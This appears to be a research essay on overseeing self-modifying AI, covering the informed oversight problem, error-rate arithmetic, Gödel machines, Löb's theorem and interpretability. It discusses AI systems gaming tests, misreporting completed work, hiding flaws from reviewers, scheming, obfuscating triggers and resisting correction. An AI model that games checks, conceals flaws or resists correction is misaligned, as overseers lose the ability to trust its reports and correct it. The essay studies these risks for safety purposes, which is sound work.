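Suppose a coding agent proposes to retrain itself on its solutions to 10,000 programming tasks. The overseer has engineers train a trial copy on this data, and the copy's score on a standard benchmark rises from 70 to 76 percent. But a few hundred of the solutions contain code that recognises the supplied tests and returns the expected answers without solving the task. The agent wrote that code, so it has information about the data that the overseer lacks. A model trained on the data is likely to learn to do the same.

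In Christiano's notation, the proposed change is the output y, and its true value U is how well the successor behaves in everything it later does. A wrong score does much more damage for a self-modification than for a novel, for reasons drawn partly from Christiano and partly from others' work on self-improving AI.

### What a single approval affects

An overseer that approves the retraining affects every program the successor writes, whereas a reader who overrates a copied novel makes a mistake about only one book. The approval has this wider effect because, in Everitt and colleagues' definition, a self-modifying action selects the agent's next policy.

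The successor may also help to judge the next change. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* describes a plan in which researchers and many copies of one agent assess whether the next agent is safe. If they conclude that it is, the new agent joins them in assessing the one after it. For example, a coding agent that has learned to pass tests without solving the tasks would be a poor choice to write its successor's tests.

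Tests may not reveal the flaw, because they cover only situations somebody thought of. In *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*, Christiano is most concerned about design errors that would stay hidden, presumably because the resulting AI has a motive to hide them. The retrained coding agent could pass the tests without that motive, because its flaw is doing well on tests.

Finally, the agent that proposes a change may know about a flaw that the overseer doesn't. This is the informed oversight problem. A programmer who knows of a bug usually wants it fixed, but an agent rewarded for approved changes earns more if nobody finds the bug.

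Together, these premises mean that a good average score is not enough for an overseer that approves self-modifications. If an overseer badly misjudges one summary in a thousand, the user loses about a thousandth of the summaries' value, but if it misjudges one self-modification in a thousand, the user may lose most of the value of everything that comes afterwards, including later approvals.

In principle, the efficient-estimate argument still holds, but the scores would have to be extremely precise. Suppose a sound change is worth 1 and a ruinous one 0. A change with a 1 in 1,000 chance of ruin should then score 0.999, and one with a 1 in 100,000 chance should score 0.99999. If the overseer's scores are off by even 0.01 in either direction, they cannot reflect that difference, so an agent trained on them is unlikely to learn it.

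### What has to be guaranteed

The guarantee has to cover the overseer's aims, its knowledge relative to the agent, and whether both are still adequate after the change.

Christiano's statement of the problem assumes that the overseer, B, wants U to be high. This is reasonable when B is a person, or a team that a person directs. Once successors are part of later overseers, engineers have to establish that this holds for each new overseer. An overseer with bad aims would approve harmful successors, and excellent knowledge would only help it pick them.

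The overseer has to know enough about the change that the agent cannot predict the overseer's errors. In the coding example, knowing that some of the solutions recognise the tests would be enough.

Even if the overseer has good aims and enough knowledge today, a self-modification may undermine them. For example, a successor might be as honest as the agent it replaces and do excellent work, but write code that people find much harder to read. The overseer would then understand less of what it reviews, so its approvals would become less reliable even though nobody's aims had changed.

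In Wei Dai's general model of AI development, summarised in *The Alignment Newsletter #11* (2018), a team of humans and AIs keeps developing new AIs and adding them to the team, while preserving alignment at every step. By mathematical induction, the team stays aligned if it starts out aligned and an aligned team only makes additions that leave it aligned. The second condition is hard to meet because a team with good intentions can still fail to recognise a bad addition. Each addition must therefore preserve the team's ability to judge the next one, as well as its good intentions.

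*Automated alignment is harder than you think* sets a similar requirement. The assessors it describes estimate the probability that the next agent is not *scheming*, which means covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. If that agent will do alignment research, they must also judge whether anyone will be able to check its research well enough to assess the agent that follows it.

### How small the error has to be

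Suppose that each approved change has a probability p of introducing a serious flaw, and that the flaws occur independently. The probability that n changes all succeed is then

(1 − p)^n.

| Number of changes | All succeed if p is 1 in 100 | All succeed if p is 1 in 1,000 | Largest p that gives 99 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99% | About 1 in 1,000 |
| 100 | 37% | 90% | About 1 in 10,000 |
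| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% | About 1 in 100,000 |
| 1,000,000 | Practically 0 | Practically 0 | About 1 in 100 million |

An overseer that errs once in 1,000 approvals has only a 37 percent chance of approving 1,000 changes without letting through a serious flaw. For a 99 percent chance, it can err only about once in 100,000 approvals.

A good track record cannot establish an error rate that low in any reasonable time. If 1,000 changes in a row have gone well, a standard statistical bound gives 95 percent confidence that p is below about 3 in 1,000. At that rate, there would be only a 5 percent chance that the next 1,000 changes all succeed. The overseer would need about 300,000 changes without a failure to show, with the same confidence, that p is below 1 in 100,000. Any confidence beyond what the track record supports has to come from understanding why the changes are safe.

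Real errors are rarely independent, which can make a long series of changes safer. In the extreme case, the overseer's method is either sound for every change or wrong for all of them. If it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, all the changes succeed with probability 99.9 percent, however many there are. Christiano relies partly on this when he argues that a large change is not bound to fail just because it can be broken into many small ones. He writes that the failures of related changes "are highly correlated".

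The same correlation does harm among the people or models that check a single change. Suppose three reviewers each miss one flaw in ten. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss the same flaw only once in 1,000 times, but if they share all their blind spots, it happens once in ten. Three copies of one model probably share more blind spots than three people from different professions would.

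An overseer with a fairly high error rate could still be good enough if its mistakes are very reliably corrected. Let c be the chance that somebody notices a flaw and undoes the change before it does lasting harm. If p is 1 in 1,000 and c is 99 percent, only about one change in 100,000 does lasting harm, and 1,000 changes again have a 99 percent chance of going well.

This calculation assumes that the flaw leaves the means of correction intact. Let s be the share of flaws that also disable whatever would have noticed them. The rate of lasting flaws is then

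p × [s + (1 − s)(1 − c)].

If s is 5 percent, then even with perfect correction of all the other flaws, one change in 20,000 leaves a lasting flaw, and the chance that 1,000 changes leave none is only 95 percent. To bring that chance back to 99 percent, s has to be 1 percent or lower. Much of the disagreement about self-modification is about how large s is. It may not be fixed, because an agent trained on the overseer's approval will tend to propose more of the kinds of changes whose flaws the overseer misses.

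### Whether testing and undoing are enough

Alex Zhu argued in 2018 that a self-improving AI needs what he called *zero-shot reasoning*, which is reasoning reliable enough to work the first time, without learning from failed attempts. Shah (2018), in *Alignment Newsletter #13*, gives the example of an AI that observes Earth for one day and then builds a spacecraft that lands on Mars.

A stronger guarantee for a self-modification would mean proving, under some reasonable assumptions, that the change is good. Zhu contrasted this with merely being very cautious, where the AI thinks hard about a change and goes ahead if it finds no reason against it. Such caution fails if the AI misses a reason.

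Zhu expected an AI to act for a while, reconsider, update its plan and carry on, perhaps millions or billions of times. During a very rapid improvement, he thought, it could do the equivalent of millions of years of human thinking within hours. Each round is a chance to introduce a critical error, so over a million rounds the tolerable error rate per round falls to about 1 in 100 million. He thought that AIs improving this rapidly would most likely make changes complex enough to need this sort of reasoning, and that the first AIs with human-level abilities might.

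Shah objected that this picture assumes an AI explicitly maximises a utility function, so that a small error could send it in a random direction. He expected powerful systems to be different, and expected errors mostly to make them worse at their work. His example was OpenAI Five, a set of neural networks trained to play the video game Dota 2. One bug gave the networks a negative reward for reaching level 25, and they still learned to play well. A developer who introduces such a bug sees slower learning and can undo the change. An AI could be more careful still by testing a modified copy of itself in an isolated environment, on problems where it expects the change to help or to do harm.

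The OpenAI Five example also supports the other side. Shah's own newsletter reported that a version of the code with a serious bug had still learned to beat humans, and called this "Not encouraging for safety". Good performance is weak evidence that a system has no serious flaws, since a system can perform well despite having one.

Another participant in the discussion suggested that many such bugs come in pairs that cancel out. A program might minimise where it should maximise, but also have an objective with the wrong sign. It behaves normally until somebody corrects one of the two mistakes, and then it does the opposite of what its designers wanted. Shah answered that the designers would notice immediately, and would either restore the old version or find the other mistake. That seems right for a reversal this obvious, but it also depends on the change not affecting whoever has to notice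 it.

The participant then asked about changes to the way a program evaluates its own changes, and brought up Eurisko, Douglas Lenat's program from the early 1980s. Eurisko discovered rules of thumb, including rules about its own performance. Kenyon's *EURISKO* reproduces a 1984 account of one of them. The program found that rules written by people tended to be better than its own, so it made a rule to delete any machine-made rule. Luckily, the first rule it deleted was that one.

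With a different order of deletion, Eurisko could have lost much of what it had learned, but probably only until the next day. According to the Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Eurisko the computer with a mind of its own*, Lenat left the program running each night, then read the results in the morning and weeded out mistakes. This worked because Lenat was not part of the program, so nothing Eurisko did to its rules could affect his ability to see that something had gone wrong.

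An AI that supervises its own changes has no such outsider. The participant described an AI that considers a change and believes it will affect only its actions, not its values. The AI reasons that if the change turns out badly, its future self will be disappointed and repair it. But the change also alters what disappoints its future self, so the repair never happens. This is the kind of flaw counted in s.

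The same participant worried about an AI that changes itself recklessly, where each change looks worthwhile but the policy of accepting them leads to disaster. This can happen even if the agent calculates correctly. Suppose every change makes the agent 1 percent more valuable but has a 0.5 percent chance of ruining it. An agent that compares expected values one change at a time accepts, because 1.01 × 0.995 is slightly more than 1. After 1,000 changes, the expected value has grown about 140-fold, but all of it comes from the 0.7 percent of cases in which the agent has avoided ruin.

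Shah thought these objections implied that the AI was much less capable than a person. He believed he could make a better human with high confidence if he had a tool for modifying humans that he understood reasonably well and was allowed to try things out first. He expected a capable AI to realise that a change might compromise its ability to fix problems, and so to test the change on a copy. The other participant thought that reasoning correctly about self-modification might require a complicated theory, and that an AI could become able to modify itself before realising it needed one. They agreed that this was a central point of disagreement.

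Testing on a copy does answer the case of the missing disappointment, because the unmodified original can still judge the result by its old standards. It helps less when the tests cannot reveal the flaw, as with the coding agent. Shah also said that he was assuming sufficient caution from the AI, not from the researchers. In his argument, the same careful AI proposes and tests the modification, and it wants to find any flaw. An overseer facing the informed oversight problem cannot assume that the agent wants this, because the agent may earn a higher score if the flaw stays hidden.

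Zhu was mainly worried about *daemons*, processes inside an AI that pursue their own aims and might take over the mechanism meant to keep the AI on course. That worry is closer to this case. Shah accepted that daemons could exploit bugs, but thought research should target them directly. He pointed out that daemons can arise even in Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction with strong mathematical guarantees. Zhu agreed that his own approach would not stop them by itself.

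### Christiano's doubts about a special problem

Christiano did not think self-modification needed its own research programme. *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem* asks how to build an agent that pursues a goal, is willing to modify itself, and very probably still pursues the same goal afterwards. His answer starts with an agent that shares our values and estimates any quantity as well as we do. If this agent considers building another one, how good the world would be with the new agent in it is just another quantity to estimate. By assumption, it will not predictably overestimate or underestimate that quantity, so it will give the new agent the right weight in its decision without any special theory of self-modification. Developers will either solve the problem on the way to human-level AI or be able to hand it safely to an AI of that level.

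This is a good argument about an agent that people have reason to trust, but it assumes that the agent shares our values. The coding agent's overseer does not know whether that is true, and without knowing it cannot use the agent's favourable estimate as evidence. Christiano's argument therefore does not solve the informed oversight problem. It does suggest that the difficulty lies in trusting whoever evaluates the change, and that self-modification adds no separate logical puzzle.

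Christiano also considered whether the need for high confidence causes problems. An AI with well-calibrated beliefs and our values would not be too reckless, because it would by construction strike the right balance between reliability and efficiency. It would turn down the run of 1,000 gambles if its users would. A more plausible danger is that careful developers wait for confidence they cannot get, while competitors move ahead and let their systems' values drift. He thought this problem could also be left to AIs, because an AI with human-level reasoning would be as good as people at judging whether a system is reliable. He saw little evidence that doing the work in advance would save much time.

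His most concrete argument is that few changes would matter. He thought that bugs would not be catastrophic until AI was doing most of the work of designing AI, and that after this point only a few changes would matter before the original work was obsolete. Ten improvements of 30 percent each multiply productivity by 1.3^10, or nearly 14. He therefore called it misleading to talk about "billions" of changes, and suggested "tens" even for the most extreme case. Over ten changes, an overseer that errs once in 1,000 approvals still has a 99 percent chance of making no serious mistake. To have the same chance over 1,000 changes, its error rate would have to be a hundred times lower.

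Developers can reduce the number of reviews by batching small changes. If they wait for a batch that would make their tools 30 percent more productive, they lose less than a quarter of their potential speed in the meantime. How much this reduces the risk depends on where the errors come from. If they come mainly from a shared fault in the review, one review of 100 edits is close to one chance of failure. If every edit carries its own risk, the batch still contains 100 chances of failure, and the reviewer has less time for each edit.

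Christiano also gave reasons to think that s is small. An error that conceals itself must leave the program behaving almost exactly as intended while subtly changing what it optimises, and ordinary bugs seldom do both. Earlier versions of a system can monitor their successors. Deciding when to deceive takes some computation, which somebody might monitor. An unexpected situation is unlikely to disable several supervisory systems at once. Developers can also choose designs in which a good system would have to pass through many failing or obviously bad versions before becoming deceptive.

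These reasons are fairly convincing for accidental flaws but weaker for flaws that a search has selected. Christiano wrote that bugs are hardest to deal with in computer security, where an adversary looks for improbable corner cases, and that AI design generally has no adversary. The closest thing he could find was an AI's drive to maximise its goals, which he did not consider relevantly similar. But training on an overseer's approval searches for whatever the overseer overrates, as his own statement of the informed oversight problem implies. If the agent proposing changes was trained this way, developers should expect hidden flaws more often than chance would produce them.

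A mistake could also persist if the first AI wrongly rejects some pattern of reasoning and designs successors that reject it too, leaving none to correct it. Christiano doubted this, since an AI trying to predict the world well will adopt whatever patterns lead to correct predictions. That should correct mistakes about arithmetic or physics, but it would help less with a mistaken view of what users ought to want, which could persist through any number of correct predictions.

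### AI systems that work on their successors

AI agents already do some alignment research. So far, according to *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, people have invented the measures of alignment and agents have worked to improve the scores on them.

The danger depends on how much of the approval models do, in addition to the development work. A model that drafts most of a successor's code has many opportunities to introduce a flaw, but people can still catch it if they design the tests and judge the results themselves. In the early stage of automation that the paper describes, people make most of the important judgments, such as whether a result will hold outside the experiment. Later, agents propose the research directions, invent the measures and increasingly write the safety assessments. People then read the results without having done the work, as a funding body does with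 a grant.

The paper gives other reasons besides training on flawed human approval to expect errors that reviewers miss. Agents make mistakes that no human colleague would, so reviewers don't think to check for them. For instance, an agent might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which could reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. Agents can also produce so much research that reviewers have to rush. And if agents invent a faulty measure of alignment, all later research that tries to improve on that measure inherits the fault.

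Developers' own tests show that current models sometimes cheat or misreport their work when a task is too hard. The paper cites Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.7 tries to cheat the tests in 45 percent of attempts at impossible coding tasks, and OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.5 falsely claims to have completed such a task in 29 percent of samples. Because the tasks were designed to be impossible, these figures don't measure how often models cheat in normal work. They also describe errors that somebody caught, and according to the paper, many such errors are still relatively easy to catch.

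An assessment can go wrong even if every study behind it is sound. The paper describes ten hypothetical studies that each give evidence that the next agent is not scheming, but all assume the same theory of why agents behave as they do. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose each study has a 30 percent chance of missing a scheming agent. If those chances are independent, all ten miss it about 6 times in a million. But if the shared theory has a 5 percent chance of being wrong, and all ten studies miss the agent when it is, then they all miss it at least 5 percent of the time. An overseer that treated the studies as independent would be far too confident.

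Most sciences can recover from mistakes like these because later experiments expose them. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether, but gave up the idea after experiments and a better theory. Alignment research lacks a safe way to discover such mistakes, because an overly optimistic assessment may come to light when an AI already in use does something harmful. The paper therefore concludes that developers must train agents to do these hard-to-check tasks reliably the first time. This is close to what Zhu asked for, but without the requirement for proofs. It applies to the agents that researchers would use in the near future as well as to an AI that is rapidly improving.

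The paper proposes an experiment that could measure how often such errors would get through, but it does not report a measurement itself. One team would prompt an agent to hide errors in a collection of research papers, and another team would try to find them with the help of agents. Repeating this with different review methods would show which errors each method misses and give a first estimate of the chance that a reviewer misses a flaw the author knows about.

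## Requiring a proof before each change

Alex Zhu wanted a self-improving AI to prove that a change is good before making it. The Gödel machine is the best-known design that works this way. Requiring a proof prevents some of the errors an overseer might make, but someone still has to tell the machine what "good" means.

### How the Gödel machine decides

As Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, describes it, the machine starts with two programs. One deals with the outside world and can be any ordinary learning algorithm, even a poor one. The other, the *proof searcher*, looks for improvements. It reasons from *axioms*, statements that the designers supply and the machine takes as true. These describe the hardware, the machine's own initial code, whatever the designers know about the environment, and the *utility* that the machine should maximise. Typically, utility is the total reward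 the machine can expect from now until the end of its life:

u = E[r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T)],

where r(t) is the reward received at step t and T is the last step.

The searcher generates pairs of replacement code, called *switchprog*, and an attempted proof. The instructions for extending a proof cannot insert an incorrect step, so nobody has to check the finished proof separately. The searcher is looking for a proof that running switchprog now leads to higher utility than leaving the code as it is, a statement called the *target theorem*. As soon as the searcher finds such a proof, the machine runs switchprog, which may replace any part of the code, including the proof searcher.

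"Leaving the code as it is" includes continuing to search. Suppose a rewrite would raise utility from 100 to 110, but the machine would probably find a much better one within the hour if it kept searching. Continuing to search may then be worth more than 110. If it is, the target theorem is false and the machine keeps searching. Schmidhuber therefore calls the changes globally optimal, given the axioms and the machine's resources.

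A Gödel machine has to ignore every improvement that it cannot prove is beneficial. Some true statements have no proof from its axioms, and others have proofs too long for its time and memory. Engineers often adopt unproved changes because experiments support them, which counts against Schmidhuber's answer that humans cannot do much either if no proof exists. The Darwin Gödel Machine, one of the self-editing programs that *Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents* cites, does not require proofs.

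Even a proved change can turn out badly, because utility is an average over futures that the axioms treat as possible. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that the prior probabilities behind this average are arbitrary, so a proof about the environment is no more reliable than a statistical calculation. If the axioms put the chance of a hardware fault at one in a million and the real chance is one in a thousand, the machine's proofs will use the wrong number.

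### Trusting a successor's proofs

A rewrite that only speeds up a sorting routine is fairly easy to reason about, because the new code gives the same answers as the old. A successor smarter than its parent is harder to reason about, because if the parent could work out everything the successor would do, it would hardly need the successor. *Robust Delegation*, an online chapter from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), says the parent instead needs *Vingean reflection*, the ability to trust its future self to pursue its goals intelligently without predicting exactly what that self will do, much as a person visiting a new city plans the driving route but not every step. Classical decision theory has trouble describing this kind of trust, because it assumes that agents already know every logical consequence of what they know.

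A natural approach is to prove something general about all the successor's actions. Suppose the parent and successor both reason in a logical system S. The parent reads the successor's code and confirms that it acts only after proving, in S, that the action is safe. To conclude that the actions will be safe, the parent needs to know that whatever S proves is true. If S is consistent and includes basic arithmetic, the parent cannot prove this in S. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff described this difficulty, the *Löbian obstacle*, in 2013.

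*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (Weaver, 2013) describes a machine that is allowed to perform an action once it has verified a sentence A. The machine builds an assistant that reasons in the same system, and the assistant reports that it has proved A. The machine now knows that A is provable, but it cannot infer A from this. It has to check every line of the proof itself, even though it already knows the check will succeed.

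The obstacle comes from Löb's theorem. If S can prove "if A is provable, then A", then S can already prove A. *Embedded Agency* writes it as

□(□A → A) → □A,

where □ means "is provable". The proof takes four steps.

1. In S, one can construct a sentence L that is equivalent to "if L is provable, then A".
2. Suppose L is provable. Checking a proof is a mechanical calculation, so S can also prove that L is provable. Together with L itself, this gives a proof of A. The whole argument can be carried out inside S, so S proves "if L is provable, then A is provable".
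3. Now add the trust that the parent wants, "if A is provable, then A". Combined with step 2, it gives "if L is provable, then A", which is equivalent to L.
4. S has now proved L, so it also proves that L is provable. By step 3, A follows.

The argument works for any A, so if S could prove this trust statement for every sentence, it would prove every sentence, including 0 = 1 and "this action is safe" for every possible action.

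A parent can still trust a successor that reasons in a weaker system. If the parent reasons in S plus the assumption that everything S proves is true, it can trust a successor that reasons in S, but not one that reasons in the parent's own system. That successor can in turn trust only agents that reason in a still weaker system. Each generation can prove less than the one before, which is a poor basis for self-improvement. A Gödel machine can face the same obstacle, because the justification for a rewrite may depend on later rewrites that the successor will make based on its own proofs.

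Weaver considers letting the machine act whenever it learns that A is provable, even if it hasn't proved A. This works for the assistant but not in every case. Suppose the machine may act if A(n) holds for every number n. It might prove that each A(n) is provable and still be unable, even in principle, to prove that they all hold. Weaver therefore adds a notion of *assertibility*, meaning that a perfect rational justification exists. The enlarged system can prove that all its theorems are assertible. It stays consistent partly because it leaves out the general rule that assertible sentences are true. If the original axioms are true, the system never proves a false statement of arithmetic, or proves that a false one is assertible. A designer could therefore let a machine act when it proves that the condition for acting is assertible, at least if that condition is a statement of arithmetic.

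The obstacle also affects standard logics of knowledge and belief, including ones used in game theory and computer science. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that these logics become inconsistent when agents can reason about themselves in this way and proposes two replacements that avoid the problem.

Making trust too easy causes the *procrastination paradox*. Suppose an agent has to back up a database once, on any day it likes. Today's agent can put the job off if it concludes that tomorrow's agent will make sure it gets done, and tomorrow's agent can reason the same way about the day after. If each agent may trust the next without further grounds, they all put the job off, each concluding that a later agent will do it, and the database is never backed up.

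Some constructions avoid both problems. In one by Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, the logic contains a whole number k with no fixed value. While k is above zero, an agent may treat its successor's proofs as true, but with k reduced by one. From outside the logic, k can be as large as anyone likes, so the chain can continue for any number of generations. It is unclear what k would mean to a real agent. The Gödel machine also looks for the best action, whereas MIRI says results on Vingean reflection so far cover only limited kinds of decision-makers, such as *satisficers*, which look for an action that is good enough.

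### What the proof is about

Removing the Löbian obstacle completely would let the parent trust its successor's proofs, but those proofs would still be about whatever the designers had put in the axioms.

One of Schmidhuber's sample axioms adds 3 to the total reward whenever two specific input bits are both 1. If an overseer's score reaches the machine through those bits, a proof that a rewrite raises utility is a proof that both bits will be 1 more often. The proof is equally valid whether the overseer will send that signal because the work is good or because the rewritten machine can fool the overseer.

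A change can be bad even when the proof supporting it is correct. Suppose the coding agent that wanted to retrain itself on its own solutions has axioms that describe the overseer's method exactly: run the supplied tests and give a point for each one passed. The agent might then prove that its retrained successor will score higher, and one step of the proof could be that the successor recognises the tests and returns the expected answers.

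In Christiano's notation, the agent has proved that the change raises the expected score, E[B], while the user wants it to raise the expected true value, E[U]. Raising E[B] also raises E[U] if the score is an efficient estimate relative to the agent. The informed oversight problem is how to get such a score, so requiring a proof doesn't solve it when the true value is available only through an overseer's judgment. This conclusion is an inference from Schmidhuber's definitions and Christiano's statement of the problem, not a published theorem.

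Designers could leave out the overseer and define the true value in the axioms. This works for a sorting program, which must return the same items in the right order, but nobody has a comparable definition of an original novel or a well-defended computer. Even an exact definition is sometimes not enough. For example, the task of choosing a string that does *not* equal f(111x) is exactly defined, but an agent that chose its string honestly, by flipping coins, has no short proof that the two differ.

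An overseer that reads the proof might notice the step about recognising the tests and learn the fact it was missing. But the Gödel machine accepts any valid proof, however long and obscure, and doesn't favour proofs that draw attention to that step.

This gap has a different source from Löb's obstacle, which arises when an agent must trust reasoning like its own. If the true value had a perfect formal definition, there would be no overseer to mislead, but the parent would still face Löb's theorem whenever it relied on its successor's proofs.

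### When an agent keeps its goals

An agent that would protect its goals anyway may not need a proof requirement. Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that a rational agent would protect them, since its present goals are more likely to be achieved if its future self shares them. Everitt and colleagues found that this depends on how the agent evaluates the future. They describe three versions of a chess-playing agent that can type a command to set its measure of success permanently to the maximum.

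A *hedonistic* chess-playing agent judges each future by the utility function it will have at that time. If typing a command would make that function rate every position as perfect, typing it is the best possible move. An *ignorant* agent judges the future by its current utility function, but predicts its actions as if its current policy would stay in force. It sees no difference between leaving its circuits alone and damaging them, so it may do either. A *realistic* agent also uses its current utility function, but knows that a changed self will act differently. It foresees that typing the command would make it play worse chess, so it doesn't.

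They proved that if the realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will also choose optimally by the original utility function in the situations that actually come up. The proof assumes that the agent knows what each modification would do to it, and that neither its utility function nor its beliefs about the world depend on the modifications. The model lets the agent make any modification at any time, so the result also covers agents with fewer opportunities to modify themselves.

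The theorem protects whatever utility function the agent starts with, good or bad. Everitt and colleagues note that the theorem does not stop the agent from tampering with the chess program to make it report false wins. They also write that safety against self-modification is "of little consolation if the original utility function is bad". If the agent's utility is its overseer's score, a realistic agent will keep pursuing high scores through every self-modification, even when the best way to get them is to mislead the overseer.

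It will also resist designers who try to correct a mistaken utility function, and it may remove its own tendency to explore if exploring lowers its expected utility. Other safety features can disappear too. MIRI's example is a *quantilizer*, an agent that picks at random from, say, the top 1 percent of a trusted set of actions. It has no special reason to build a successor that limits itself in the same way.

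The theorem describes ideal agents that optimise an explicit function. A trained neural network may have no such function and is unlikely to act optimally, so developers cannot use the theorem to determine whether a particular network will keep its aims.

### Good changes that add up to a bad one

*Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents* concerns an agent that changes itself only when it can prove that the change immediately raises its utility. The paper shows that a series of such changes can destroy the guarantee that the agent learns reliably from data.

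The result depends on the *capacity* of the models that the agent can turn itself into. Capacity is often measured by the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a family of rules can sort into two groups in every possible way. Straight lines can do this for three well-placed points on a plane but never for four, so their VC dimension is 3. A family with unlimited capacity can fit any amount of data, even with random labels, so a perfect fit does not show that the chosen rule will do well on new cases.

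The paper proves that a learning guarantee covering every possible source of data is preserved if and only if there is a fixed limit on the capacity the agent can reach. In its example of how the guarantee is lost, the agent's utility rewards capacity as well as fit, so a slightly larger model is always a provable improvement and the agent never stops growing. The example doesn't refute the Gödel machine, because that machine's target theorem compares all future reward rather than the immediate gain.

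Under the paper's remedy, the agent accepts a change only if it lowers the error on separate validation data by a clear margin and keeps the new model's capacity below a cap set in advance. With high probability, every accepted change then reduces the true error by at least a chosen amount, which limits the number of changes. For example, if the error starts at 30 percent, the best model under the cap has an error of 10 percent, and each change must lower the error by at least one percentage point, the agent can make at most 20 changes. In one experiment, an agent with a cap ended with a test loss of 0.350, compared with 0.409 for an agent without one (lower is better).

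These results assume that the examples come independently from one fixed source, and the main analysis covers changes to only one part of the agent at a time. An obvious objection is that modern neural networks often generalise well despite enormous capacity. The paper argues in response that the risk builds up over hundreds of changes. Its experiments illustrate this, but they don't show that it happens in large systems. A system that loses a guarantee covering every possible source of data may still learn well from the data it actually receives.

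The remedy also takes the labels as given. If an overseer supplied them, a lower "true error" means closer agreement with the overseer on new cases, including those where the overseer is wrong.

### A claim that certification is impossible

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, makes the much broader claim that no algorithm can certify in advance that a general, self-modifying AI will stay safe. He argues that only systems whose behaviour has stopped changing can be certified in this way.

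He starts from Rice's theorem of 1953. If a property depends only on what programs compute, and some programs have it while others don't, then no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property. He applies this to whether a program keeps the same safety status after a self-modification. His theorem assumes that a program that never produces output counts as unsafe and stays unsafe, and that the modification makes at least one safe program unsafe. Under these assumptions, no algorithm can decide for every program whether its status will stay the same.

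He then concludes that even if a program is known to be safe now, no algorithm can decide whether it will be safe after the next change. His own example shows that this does not follow. In it, a program is safe if it gives an answer for every input, and the modification turns every program into one that gives an answer for no input except possibly 0. Every safe program becomes unsafe, so an algorithm that always outputs "no" is always right. No algorithm can decide whether the program was safe to begin with.

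A corrected version might hold for other kinds of modification, but it would still concern an algorithm that has to give the right answer for every program. An overseer doesn't need such an algorithm. It can reject any change for which it finds no proof, as the Gödel machine does, though it will then reject some good changes. Gumbau Mezquita acknowledges this trade-off, and also acknowledges that whether a particular system ever becomes unsafe is an empirical question.

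He argues that adding supervisors doesn't help, because a supervisor able to check a general AI must itself be a general AI and therefore needs its own supervisor. His theorem assumes that each supervisor also modifies itself in ways that can make it unsafe. Developers could avoid this by keeping the supervisor fixed while it reviews a change.

He has a separate argument about fixed supervisors that rely on tests, which comes closer to the informed oversight problem. For any supervisor that checks behaviour on a finite set of inputs and approves whatever passes, he constructs a series of programs that behave well on those inputs and badly on all others. The coding agent's successor would do much the same if it recognised the supplied tests. But the construction covers only supervisors that judge a program by its behaviour. A program that behaves well only on the tested inputs needs some way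 to recognise them, and a supervisor that also reads the code might find that mechanism.

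## Inspecting the agent's computation

In the oracle model, an overseer that has the agent's query record could expose cheating with a single check. Real systems have no such record, and in his 2016 post Christiano considered two substitutes. Engineers could train only agents that people can understand, or they could train a second model to inspect the agent and explain how it works.

### Agents whose workings people can follow

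Under the first proposal, A belongs to a class of models whose computation B can understand. B follows the computation that led to y, learns whatever A learned along the way, and uses that knowledge to score y. An overseer that could follow the novel-writing agent's computation would see the agent start from an existing book.

Nobody can make sense of arbitrary programs by inspecting their computation. Programmers can *obfuscate* a program by rewriting it so that it gives the same outputs but its steps no longer make sense to a reader. In a mild example, a program computes the SHA-256 value of each input, compares it with 256 stored bits, and misbehaves if they match. Someone who reads every line learns that some input may trigger the misbehavior, but has no practical way to find out which one. The program's author knows because they picked the input first. Stronger obfuscation aims to hide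 even the comparison. Training on a score does nothing to prevent obfuscation, because an obfuscated agent and a readable one with the same outputs get the same score.

Engineers would therefore have to restrict the kind of agent they train. Christiano saw partial hope in agents that look up documents in view of the overseer. If the novel-writing agent has to request each book from a separate library, the overseer has a short list of books to compare with the manuscript and doesn't need to understand anything else about how the agent writes. But an agent that has already trained on those books may have stored enough of one in its weights to copy it without requesting it.

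A more general drawback, according to Arbital, is that B has to understand something about A's mental architecture. A method that depends on one architecture may have to be reinvented for the next.

Later work on this version belongs to *mechanistic interpretability*, the study of what happens inside neural networks and how it produces their behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys the field and includes several ways to make networks understandable by design. One is to train a network in which most weights are zero, so that a person has fewer connections to trace. The survey also covers tools that link a model's output to its training data. One of them, OLMoTrace, finds passages in the output that match the training data word for word, so it would detect a copied novel but probably not a reworded one.

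Researchers' understanding of how models work has not kept up with what the models can do. Barez and colleagues call this the *interpretability gap* and warn that it may widen as models grow. They also say it is unclear whether current interpretability methods can catch the failures that behavioural tests miss.

Commercial developers may also move towards designs that are harder to follow. Fortune (2026) reported that several safety experts were alarmed by OpenAI's use of *looped transformers* in its model GPT-6 Astra. A looped transformer runs its internal state through the same layers repeatedly, so it can do more of its reasoning without writing it out. The experts were less worried about Astra than about other companies extending the technique until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard.

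### A second model that reads the first

Christiano's second proposal leaves A as it is and adds a model C. C reads A's internal state and writes an explanation z, and B reads z before scoring y. People then don't need to be able to understand A, provided that C can.

His objection was that A's internal representations are shaped to help A, not C. Gradient descent adjusts the early layers of a network so that their results are useful to its later layers. Nothing in this process makes them useful to a different model, much as one person's private shorthand may be no help to a colleague. (A might be better placed to write the explanation itself, but that raises questions about how to reward it.)

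Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) came close to testing this objection directly in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*. They trained several models to explain the *activations* of one target model, Llama-3.1-8B. Activations are the numbers a network computes at each layer while it processes an input. In the first task, the explainer had to describe what kind of text activates a given direction in the space of these activations, such as "city names". Another model compared the descriptions with reference answers. The researchers then tested the explainers on whole activations, which the explainers had not seen in training, and measured how well each description predicted the target's real activity.

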